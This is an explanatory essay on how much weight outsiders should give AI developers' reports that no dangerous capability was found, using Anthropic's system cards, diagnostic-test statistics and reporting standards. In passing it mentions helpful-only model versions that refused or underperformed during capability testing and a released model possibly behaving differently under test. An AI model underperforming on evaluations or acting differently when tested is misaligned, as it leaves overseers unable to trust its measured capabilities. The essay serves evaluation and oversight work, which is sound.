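# How informative are AI developers' reports that no dangerous capability was found?

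## What a negative declaration says and how one is made

Before releasing large AI models, the companies that build them run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test for abilities that could enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The leading developers' safety policies also define capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. These developers usually publish a system card with each new model, which describes the tests and the company's safety conclusions. A negative declaration is a statement in the system card that the model did not cross a threshold. Few people outside the company can repeat the tests behind this statement, but many make decisions that depend on whether it is true.

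Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a language model released on 22 September 2026, contains two negative declarations and one positive conclusion. Anthropic treats the model as having reached the CB-1 threshold, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons, but not the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel ones. On the automation of AI research, it reports that its internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. It released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

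The full definitions are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model that the company had released three weeks before. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (such as an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons of this type. Anthropic illustrates the second definition with a hypothetical team that has ample resources and wants to take a new agent from design to dissemination. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. If the model can replace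 that specialist, it has CB-2 capabilities. A model could therefore greatly help trained scientists and still not meet the CB-2 threshold.

For AI research, the concern is a system that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic looks for signs of this by checking whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of Anthropic's own pace of progress and whether a model comes close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers.

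### From threat model to published sentence

A declaration begins with a threat model, an account of who might cause which harm and how an AI system would contribute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four: sabotage by AI models inside organisations that rely on them, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and novel chemical and biological weapons. (A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer argues how large the risks from its models are.) Anthropic chooses the list, but outsiders can read the reasoning behind each entry and see what is left out. Offensive hacking, for example, is not on the list, and Anthropic reports on it separately in its system cards, each of which deals with one new model.

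The company also writes the threshold and can change it. In February Anthropic described the novel-weapons threat in terms of "moderately resourced threat actors", including teams with expert backing. By late May it had moved to the present test of substituting for a world-leading specialist, which it called a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a public record of changes to companies' terms. ("RSP" is the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety policy.) In February Anthropic judged that its best model could not yet give uplift, meaning a useful gain in ability, to well-resourced actors working on novel weapons. In June Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, but still placed the model below CB-2. Both documents contain a negative declaration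 about novel weapons, but they apply different thresholds. Outsiders can discover this by comparing versions of the policy, which is public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August lists revised thresholds for both novel weapons and automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.

Next, staff choose the tests. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had panels of experts and non-experts try to work out catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. It also ran a planning exercise for biologists, three automated tests relevant to CB-1 and two relevant to CB-2. Outside partners built or ran several of these, though Anthropic ran most of the card's evaluations in-house. Anthropic describes each test and says it may skip the most laborious work, such as trials of how much a model helps real people, for models that do not advance the frontier. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the public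 evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out how heavily the CB-2 finding depends on such labour-intensive exercises.

A test's usefulness depends on its sensitivity, the probability that it flags a model that has the dangerous capability, and its specificity, the probability that it clears a model that lacks it. If a test clears a model that has the capability, the result is a false negative, and so is any declaration based on it. Two of Anthropic's CB-1 tests show how the choice of threshold can raise one probability while lowering the other. On a set of virology questions that include images, the company counts any score at or above the expert average of 0.221 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. A threshold that low will seldom miss a dangerous model, but it will also flag many harmless ones. In the other test, the model designs DNA fragments that should evade screening by gene-synthesis companies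 and then assemble into a virus. The lower of the test's two levels of concern requires success on all five criteria for all ten pathogens, and Mythos 5.1 achieved this for one pathogen. A threshold that high produces few false alarms but can more easily miss a capable model. Anthropic doubts the test's scoring, which may reject some valid designs and pass some that would never yield a working virus, and it plans to drop the test.

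A score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, repeated attempts and further training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. Developers decide how much elicitation to do, and outsiders learn about it in general terms. A released model often refuses dangerous requests, which would make it look less able than it is. For the expert exercises and the CB-1 tests, Anthropic therefore relied largely on an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version from which it had removed the safety training. Even that version sometimes refused or underperformed, though Anthropic considers the effect too small to alter its conclusions. The experts found the model overconfident in its plans and poor at novel ideas, and Anthropic concedes that such faults "may be more pronounced" in the helpful-only version. Anthropic's finding that the model falls short of CB-2 rests partly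 on these faults, so the released model may be somewhat closer to the CB-2 threshold than the version the experts used.

A reader could not have predicted the published verdict on Mythos 5.1 from its test scores alone. Expert reviewers rated uplift from 0, no better than textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, comparable to a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists rated the model on a par with a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert gave a 4, which supports the negative finding. The planning exercise supports it less clearly. Five teams, each pairing biologists with specialists in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop pathogen. The two teams with plant pathologists scored slightly higher than the three without, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart, and the best generalist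 team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees with its partner, Frontier Design Group, that generalists "largely overcome the expertise gap" here. However, five teams is a small sample, and a plant pathologist with a doctorate is not one of the handful of specialists CB-2 refers to.

The rest is staff judgement. Anthropic weighed the results and concluded that the model cannot replace scarce talent because its ideas are weak, its strategic judgement is poor, it is badly calibrated and it makes errors that only an expert would catch. Anthropic publishes no formula for getting from the scores to this conclusion. According to *Section 2*, a set of reader's notes on an earlier card, the version of the policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on binary cut-offs such as the rule-out threshold, a score below which evaluators are highly confident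 that a capability is absent. Anthropic relies on judgement partly because many tests are saturated, which means that models score so high on them that the tests can no longer show a capability to be absent. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the July 2026 system card, the blogger thezvi complained that the tests of autonomy were fully saturated and that the company was "going on vibes".

Much of the judgement also rests on comparison with earlier models. Anthropic cleared Mythos 5.1 partly because it showed only modest gains over Mythos 5 and Opus 5. It then found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological work and shared several of the weaknesses that had counted against Mythos 5.1 being dangerous. The comparison saves effort and is reasonable if the earlier verdict was right. But if the verdict on Mythos 5 was a false negative, the later ones probably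 are too. Anthropic described the Mythos 5 verdict as much less clear than those on previous models.

Small choices of wording change what readers take away. In the executive summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic writes that the model has CB-1 capabilities. In the body, it writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold, and that the results support the view that this one "may" do so. For CB-2, Anthropic is more cautious in the summary, where it holds its judgement "with some uncertainty", than in the body, where it has "determined" the matter. In a test of covert influence campaigns, the helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Outsiders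 see the final text and, occasionally, a correction. Sixteen days after releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic changed its summary of the model's alignment risk, the risk from a model acting against its developers' intentions, from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card.

Finally, the company publishes, partly because laws in California and the European Union now require some disclosure. It decides what to withhold and how to present the work of others. Anthropic redacted an entire appendix of the February risk report. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic writes that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination" on AI research. One of the testers was METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR had ten business days of access for its capability tests, gave Anthropic the chance to review and edit its summary, and states that it did not set out to verify compliance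 with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Both accounts can be accurate, but someone who read only Anthropic's sentence would probably think the testing showed more than METR claims.

### Four statements that are easily confused

"We found no such capability" reports the result of a search. For example, Anthropic writes of hacking that it sees "no indication" that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities. That statement would be true even if the tests had been too weak to reveal anything.

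"The capability is absent" is a statement about the model, so it is false if the model has the capability, however careful the search was. Anthropic made such a claim in July when it wrote that Claude Opus 5 "does not cross" its threshold for automated AI research. In most negative declarations, the developer infers that the model lacks a capability because the search didn't find it, but doesn't say that this is an inference. The inference is justified only if the tests were sensitive and the elicitation was thorough.

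The statement "We cannot rule it out" leaves open whether a model has the capability. In its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to require a stricter set of protections under the company's policy, known as ASL-3, and it released the model under those protections. Several developers adopted this wording during 2025. The CB-1 conclusion on recent models is similar, since Anthropic says that it treats them "conservatively" as having crossed the threshold. Citing that conclusion as proof that Claude can guide a novice to a weapon overstates it.

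When a developer says that a capability may be present but safeguards make the model safe, different evidence matters: how well the company's filters block dangerous exchanges, whom it exempts from them, and whether a thief could copy the model. Anthropic claims that such measures make the catastrophic risk from CB-1 capabilities "low, but still not negligible", which a capability test cannot confirm or refute. Anthropic adds that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold when such measures are in place. The public may then learn less about what the model can do.

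The Opus 5.5 card reports that the model lacks the novel-weapons capability, but Anthropic applies safeguards anyway. If the model does have the capability, the safeguards would still keep most users from using it. Biological filters provide no such backup for the declaration on AI research, where the user of most concern is Anthropic itself.

### Who relies on the sentence

Regulators read a declaration to decide whether a developer has followed its own published framework and whether to ask for more information. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for this purpose, covering California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act's code of practice.

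Customers often decide whether to adopt a model, and what controls to add, from a much shorter text. On its Transparency Hub, a website that summarizes its system cards, Anthropic says it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with certain protections, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". A buyer who relied on the trade press would have learned less. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) covers the biological safeguards, the outside testers and Anthropic's admission that current evaluations cannot identify every potential failure, but omits both CB thresholds.

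Rival developers use each other's declarations to judge how far ahead or behind they are and how cautious they can be while staying competitive. The declarations also inform risk assessments. In its risk reports, Anthropic estimates how much danger its systems add to that already posed by other companies' models, which requires some idea of what those models can do.

The public, and the politicians who answer to it, decide whether to accept the pace of development or press for limits. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names two external evaluators near the top and refers readers to the system card for details.

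These readers fear different mistakes. A test with poor specificity harms biologists whose legitimate work the filters block, though they can apply to Anthropic for an exemption. If the test has poor sensitivity, the harm would fall on people who have never used the model and have no comparable way to contest the finding.

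## How much a negative result should change an outsider's estimate

An outsider who reads a negative declaration has to decide how much to lower their estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous, which here means that it has the capability the threshold describes. Doctors have a standard method for solving the same problem when a patient's test comes back negative.

The method uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. As Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, explain, the odds after a test result equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of getting that result if the condition is present, divided by the probability of getting it if the condition is absent. A dangerous model gets a negative with probability 1 − sensitivity, and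 a harmless model gets one with a probability equal to the specificity. Therefore:

**odds after a negative = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity**

If an outsider starts with a prior probability of 20% that a model is dangerous, and the test has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.8, or 0.125, and lowers the probability to about 3%. These figures are illustrative, as are all the priors, sensitivities and specificities given for AI tests below. Out of 1,000 models, 200 would be dangerous. The test would clear 20 of those and 640 of the 800 harmless ones, so 20 of the 660 cleared models would be dangerous. With a sensitivity of only 0.5, the test would clear 100 dangerous models, so 100 of the 740 cleared models, or about 13.5%, would be dangerous. If the developer declares a negative whatever the test finds, the probability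 stays at 20%, because a dangerous model would have received the same declaration.

The first of these cases is close to ordinary medical practice. *Moving beyond sensitivity and specificity*, a guide for clinicians, gives the example of a woman with a 17% chance of having a deep vein thrombosis. A negative result from a test with a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.77 lowers her chance to about 3%.

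A test can be good at confirming a condition and still be poor at ruling it out. In the data that Deeks and Altman use, 28.4% of patients with obstructive airway disease had smoked the equivalent of at least a pack a day for 40 years, against 1.4% of people without the disease. If someone has a 10% chance of having the disease, learning that they smoked that much raises it to about 70%, but learning that they smoked less lowers it only to about 7.5%, since most people with the disease also smoked less.

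*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better prompting or tools. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of it, so the paper concludes that failure is not, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is absent. Failure is strong evidence when the test's sensitivity is high, so the question is whether anyone can show that it is. The likelihood ratio for a negative result is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, and Deeks and Altman give 0.1 as the usual level below which a ratio counts as strong evidence against a diagnosis. With a specificity of 0.8, a test needs a sensitivity above 0.92 to get below that level.

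Even a highly sensitive test can produce an uninformative negative result if it also flags most harmless models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's research lab, gives the example of an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones. If the attack fails against a particular model, that is no evidence about whether the model is safe.

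### The sensitivity of the whole process

Outsiders usually see only the developer's published report and not the test result itself, so they also have to allow for the possibility that the report misstates the result. Suppose the test has a sensitivity of 0.9 but the developer reports half of all positive results as negative. Of the 200 dangerous models, the test misses 20 and flags 180, and the developer reports 90 of those 180 as negative. Of the 800 harmless models, 640 pass, and the developer reports another 80 as negative despite a false alarm. So 110 of the 830 models reported as negative are dangerous, or about 13%. The share is almost the same for an honestly reported test with a sensitivity of 0.5, and an outsider who sees only the report could not tell the two cases apart.

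The process can lose sensitivity without any dishonesty. Staff may leave the relevant threat out of the threat model, choose a task that doesn't capture it, elicit the capability poorly, score a good answer as a bad one, or explain away a worrying score. Even if evidence of danger survives each of these five stages nine times out of ten, the sensitivity of the whole process is only 0.9^5, or about 0.59, so it would miss about four dangerous models in ten.

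A surveillance system can be much less sensitive than the test it relies on. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance* (Watkins, Martin and colleagues, 2009) measured this gap for polio in Australia. The laboratory test detects the virus in about 97% of samples that contain it. But laboratories test only children with sudden paralysis, which occurs in at most about 2% of infections. A doctor also has to report the case, and someone has to collect two stool samples in time. The chance that the whole system would detect polio in a given month was 8.2% with one infection per 100,000 people, and 0.9% with one per million. Using the laboratory's 97% to interpret a month without cases would therefore have overstated the system's sensitivity more than tenfold.

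Equivalents of the 97% and the 8.2% are hard to find for an AI developer's process, especially the 8.2%. Developers can estimate a test's sensitivity by running it on a positive control, a model known to have the capability, and measuring how often the test detects it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate. A published rate would still cover only the stages that the control went through, and would be too high if the new model behaved differently during testing. Sensitivity may also vary with how dangerous the model is. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) therefore treats it as a function of the level of danger, but concedes that the available evidence may show only how well tests work at one level relative to another.

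### The same declaration for a more capable model

As models improve, an outsider has reason to raise the prior. The likelihood ratio of the test may stay the same, but a negative then leaves a higher probability of danger. With a specificity of 0.8, the illustrative results are:

| Probability before the declaration | After a negative, sensitivity 0.9 | After a negative, sensitivity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
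| 5% | 0.7% | 3% |
| 20% | 3% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 11% | 38% |
| 80% | 33% | 71% |

A negative result that would have been reassuring about an early model can therefore leave a later model more likely than not to be dangerous, even if the developer runs the same test just as carefully. If the prior probability of danger is 80%, a negative result on the better test still leaves a one in three chance that the model is dangerous.

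Science in School's *How to understand a COVID-19 test result* considers 100 people who each have an 80% chance of infection, perhaps because they have symptoms and have been exposed. A test with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95% gives negative results to 24 infected people and 19 uninfected ones, so more than half of the negatives are wrong. The article warns against trusting an "objective" test so much that one ignores symptoms and local infection rates. For AI, the comparable background evidence includes a model's performance on related tasks, what rival models can do, and the developer's own doubts. Anthropic called its verdict on Mythos 5 much less clear than earlier ones, which gave outsiders a reason to start from a higher prior probability of dangerous capability for the models that followed.

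A series of past negatives also counts for less than its length suggests. Watkins and colleagues give each month's polio result less weight when carrying it forward, because a traveller may have brought in the virus since or the system may have missed an existing infection. They started from a 50% chance that Australia was free of polio. Five years of negative findings raised this to 96.9% if they assumed that polio, if present, would infect one in 100,000 people, but only to 56.5% if they assumed one in a million.

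Each new AI model may introduce a dangerous capability. Suppose the chance is 20% for every release, later models keep whatever capabilities earlier ones had, and the developer's process has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.8. After the first negative report, an outsider should put the probability of danger at 13.5%. After the second, third and fourth, it is about 22%, 27% and 31%, so the estimate more than doubles even though every report is negative. This calculation is still generous to the developer, because it assumes that each round of testing has a fresh chance to catch what the previous one missed.

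### What zero successes in *n* attempts allows

Some negative findings are based on a model trying a task *n* times and never succeeding. If its chance of success on each independent attempt is *p*, the chance that it fails every time is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula, which for a 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For ten attempts, the bound is 26%. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail every attempt in about one of every 18 sets of ten.

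For large *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend this shortcut when *n* is above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They wrote for surgeons, some of whom claimed that their operations had no deaths or even no complications. Kaur applies the exact formula to a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. If none of them produces a harmful output, the upper bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce more than 5,000 harmful outputs.

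The same negative result can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how rare the behaviour is. Kaur calculates that a model that gives harmful outputs 1% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of producing none across all 520 prompts. At a rate of one in 1,000 the chance is 59%, and at one in 10,000 it is 95%. Kaur assumes these rates rather than measuring them, but the arithmetic is sound. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) offers a partial remedy: estimate how likely each test query is to elicit the behaviour, and extrapolate from the riskiest ones. With 1,000 queries, the method can forecast the worst case among 100,000, though the forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of queries.

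All of this assumes that the attempts are independent. Test writers often produce many variants of one template, and a model that refuses one variant tends to refuse the others. If 520 prompts came in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, they would carry roughly as much information as 150 independent prompts. Kaur also points out that an expert who asks a hundred questions, each building on the last answer, has run only one trial.

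The upper bound is not the best estimate of the risk either. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent that radiologists have given to 167 patients without a serious reaction. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the reaction rate, twelve times the old agent's rate. But if doctors had good reason to expect the new agent to be about as safe as the old one, their estimate should now be about 0.02%. Winkler and colleagues recommend using such prior knowledge openly instead of relying on a worst case. Outsiders assessing a new AI capability have no long record from an older product to start from, and the trend in earlier models may push the estimate up.

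A bound from a test also applies only to tasks like those in the test, attempted in the same way, and not to real-world harm. Kaur shows that a perfect record on one set of tasks places no limit on the rate of harm in another unless one assumes some link between them. Someone planning an attack will choose their own tasks and tools, and may supply skills that the model lacks. Barnett and Thiergart cite a model that could exploit 5% of a set of software flaws in the original test and 71% once other researchers had given it better tools. Harm can also be less likely than success on the test, because a person who gets useful answers from a model may still fail to obtain materials or may be caught. To turn a success rate on test tasks into a probability of harm, one needs to estimate all these factors and how many people will try.

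*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises people who read "no serious adverse effects" in a medical trial to ask two questions. The first is how thoroughly the researchers looked, and the second is how many patients they studied and for how long. Both questions also apply to an AI developer's report that it found no dangerous capability, and the sample size is only part of the answer to the second.

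### Several negatives from similar tests

A system card usually reports several tests for each threshold, but their likelihood ratios can be multiplied together only if the tests are independent. Negative results from three independent tests, each with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.8, would reduce a prior of 20% to about 6%. If the three tests always agree, the second and third add nothing, and the probability stays at the 13.5% reached after the first.

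Real tests usually fall between these extremes. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among patients who tested negative on the first. The infections that remain are disproportionately ones that this kind of test misses, so retesting may tell doctors little. In *Utility of retesting for diagnosis of SARS-CoV-2/COVID-19 in hospitalized patients*, doctors retested 19 patients within 24 hours because they strongly suspected covid-19 despite a negative result. All 19 tested negative again, and the hospital dropped the policy because it saw no clinical benefit. The repeat results could not show whether the patients were free of the virus or the second test had missed it for the same reason as the first.

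Even a small chance that tests share a flaw limits how far any number of negative results should lower an outsider's estimate. Suppose several tests each have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, but there is a 10% chance of a flaw that makes them all come back negative whatever the model can do. If the initial probability that the model has the capability is 20%, one negative lowers it to about 5.5% and two lower it to about 4%. Without the possible flaw, two would have lowered it to 0.4%. Ten negatives leave the probability at about 11%, higher than after one, because so many negatives in a row are a sign that the tests are not working. If they were working, even a harmless model would set off at least one false alarm in ten tests about nine times out of ten.

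*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same effect in several settings. In its model of police line-ups, a 1% chance that the line-up is biased against the suspect makes it impossible to reach 95% certainty of guilt, however many witnesses agree. The turning point depends on the assumed error rates, but agreement between tests is weak evidence whenever one fault could explain all of it.

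An outsider should therefore ask what the tests in a system card have in common before counting them as separate evidence. If the helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 underperformed, for example, several of Anthropic's results would be too low for the same reason. A test by another team, with a different method and a different way of eliciting the capability, would add more evidence than another test of the same kind.

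### When a negative changes no decision

Whether a change in probability matters depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Kaur uses a standard rule from decision theory. If missing a dangerous model is *L* times as bad as taking an unnecessary precaution, one should take the precaution unless the odds of danger are below 1/*L*. For someone who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad, the cut-off is a probability of about 1%. A negative from the test with a sensitivity of 0.9 lowers the estimate from 20% to 3%, so this person should take the precaution with or without the test. A negative would change their decision only if the test had a sensitivity of at least about 0.97.

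Someone who thinks a miss is only twice as bad as an unnecessary precaution has a cut-off of 33%. They would have gone ahead at 20% anyway, so the negative doesn't change their decision either, although a positive would. With these illustrative figures, a negative changes the decision only for people who think a miss is between 4 and 32 times as bad. If the sensitivity is 0.5, the range shrinks to between 4 and about 6.

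A negative result also does not affect whether a precaution is needed when another finding already requires it. The CB-1 conclusion on Opus 5.5 already requires biological safeguards, so even a perfectly reliable finding that the model lacks CB-2 capabilities would not justify removing them.

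## Whether the published evidence supports the conclusion

Outsiders can seldom measure how sensitive a developer's tests are, but they can read the argument in a system card and judge whether the results, if accurate, would justify the conclusion. Companies in aviation, nuclear energy and other hazardous industries write such arguments out in full as safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) drafted one about hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They think that developers who rely on capability tests already make such an argument implicitly, and that writing it out shows where it could fail.

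A developer's report that it found no dangerous capability needs the support of an inability argument, an argument that the system poses no unacceptable risk because it cannot do the harmful thing, even without safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a general version, in which the developer names capability "red lines" and gives evidence that the system crosses none of them. The paper does not claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems.

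### From a score to an inability

A developer using the template first lists risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a technical person without security expertise uses the AI system to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the easiest risk models, because a system that cannot help with the least sophisticated attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that the list contains the easiest ways to cause harm. Nobody can list the new attacks that AI might make possible, so Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release to catch them and a commitment to revise the case if they appear.

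Testers cannot have a model attack a real power station, so they choose proxy tasks that need similar skills. For hacking, these are usually "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The developer then replaces the claim "the system is bad at finding vulnerabilities" with "the system fails this set of challenges". This is legitimate only if success on the challenges is a strong indicator of real-world success, and the template calls for expert opinion or experiments to show that it is.

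Next, the developer runs the tasks in one or more settings. The model may work alone, under human supervision, or as an assistant to people whose results the testers compare with those of people working without it. The results should show that the model does not raise an attacker to a higher skill tier. In the infrastructure example, the non-expert with the model should do worse than a cybersecurity apprentice. Here the developer assumes that the testing followed good practice and brought out what the model can do.

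The developer reaches its conclusion by reasoning back from the scores to the proxy tasks, from the proxy tasks to the risk models, and from the risk models to hacking as a whole. Goemans and colleagues attach each assumption to the step that needs it, as a "side-claim" requiring its own evidence, and add "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might not hold. A system card usually gives the scores and the conclusion. If it leaves out the side-claims, readers have to guess why the developer thinks the conclusion follows from the scores.

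Ideally a developer would calculate how much harm a given score implies. Goemans and colleagues decided against a numerical risk threshold because nobody could evaluate one reliably, and a number would have suggested more rigour than the methods allow. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) attempted such a calculation in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They multiply the number of attacks per year by the chance that an attack succeeds and by the harm from each success, then compare the totals with and without AI. They produced figures for hacking, using parameter values they describe as their own illustrative assumptions, but concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support any number. Developers therefore have to use judgement to get from a biology score to a conclusion about danger, and readers can assess that judgement only if the developer explains it.

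### Which scores can rule a capability out

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, gives a hypothetical example of a rule-out threshold. Science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test about problems that arise in laboratory work. Answering such questions is probably much easier than helping someone at a laboratory bench, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level ability to troubleshoot experiments. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has this ability, and the developer then has to test further.

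The reasoning has two premises: any model with the dangerous capability would score above 60%, and this model did not. The first premise means that the test has very high sensitivity at that cut-off, which is plausible when the test is clearly easier than the harmful task and covers the same skills. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example, the developer admits some doubt about whether the test covers the same skills, since about 30% of the questions concern techniques that most weapons projects would not use.

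If a test is harder than the harmful task, passing it shows that a model has the dangerous capability, but failing it is only weak evidence that the model lacks it, because a model could fail the test and still be able to do the harmful task. Anthropic's DNA-design test is closer to this type because its threshold is very high.

As models improve, developers lose the tests that are best at ruling out a dangerous capability. Once a model passes the easy tests, only harder ones can still produce a low score, and a low score on those is less reassuring. Intermediate scores neither rule the capability in nor rule it out. A developer whose model scores in this range can run a more realistic test or add safeguards as a precaution. It can also declare the capability absent on other grounds, but readers then need to know what those grounds are.

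### Strong scores and negative conclusions in 2025

By the spring of 2025, leading models were scoring as well as experts on many biology tests. That June, Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published on AI Lab Watch, examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had nonetheless concluded that their models lacked dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. On four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, its model o3 matched or beat human experts on three and did so well on the other that OpenAI described that test as nearing saturation. OpenAI didn't explain why these results put o3 just below the threshold instead of just above it. For hacking, OpenAI said its models were below the threshold because they could not "sufficiently succeed"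 at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what percentage would have been sufficient.

Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet help consistently or completely with the key bottlenecks in making a weapon. It published the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests, but no human scores to compare them with. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) later made that comparison. The model had beaten experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison favors the model on one test, because the experts answered a harder version, but a reader of Google's report would not have guessed that the scores were near expert level. Google's hacking results were low enough to make its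 negative conclusion there believable, though it gave no threshold for those tests either.

Anthropic published more detail, including thresholds for many individual tests, but according to AI Lab Watch it mostly didn't say what the thresholds meant or which tests the decision depended on. It said Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons and repeatedly noted that the model was less capable than Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic hadn't been able to rule out dangerous capabilities in Opus 4, so a weaker model could still be dangerous. When it released the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had also described one of its biology tests as saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out. In its next report, it listed the new models as below the threshold on that test without mentioning the warning.

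Anthropic ruled out catastrophic hacking capabilities in Opus 4 after the model solved two of four network challenges, up from none for Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic also ran three larger network simulations. Sonnet 3.7 had passed two of them, and Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 did "generally" better on all three.

These examples do not show that any of the conclusions was false. A model that beats experts at answering written questions might still be a poor guide to someone doing the experiment, and a high score on an easy test does not prove that a model has a dangerous capability. The companies could have argued this and given evidence about what written tests leave out. AI Lab Watch objects that they mostly gave no argument and did not say what result would have changed their minds. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a developer would have reached a different conclusion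 about a dangerous model.

The choice between two versions of a test can change what readers learn. OpenAI gave o3 a version of a virology test with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version that asks for every correct answer. Reed and colleagues point out that o3 scored 44% on that version and o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have thought that o3 was no better than o1 at this task.

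### What STREAM requires of a negative conclusion

STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its designers consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives. The criteria cover how the test relates to a threat, how the testers built and scored it, elicitation, results, comparison with humans, and interpretation. Each criterion has a minimum for partial credit and further requirements for full credit.

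Two of the criteria deal with negative conclusions. One requires the developer to state, for each test, whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. For full credit, the developer must give the score ranges that would be evidence for each, justify them, and say whether it chose them before or after running the test. The other requires the developer to say what evidence could have "falsified" its overall conclusion. A developer that declares a model safe must describe the combination of results that would have led it to declare the model dangerous. For full credit, it must also say whether it registered this interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

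McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a fictional developer that sends five conditions to the British and American governments' AI testing institutes before it begins testing. The developer will raise the model's risk level if at least three are met. One condition is that the model beats the average expert on two or more tests, and another is that it improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. Anyone who later read the results could check the verdict against this rule. Further criteria cover how long staff had to consider the results before release and whether they disagreed about what the results meant.

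A developer could meet the STREAM reporting standard and still be wrong that its model lacks a dangerous capability, since STREAM assesses the reporting and not the quality of the tests. Its designers warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. A report that meets the standard gives an expert enough information to find flaws in the tests.

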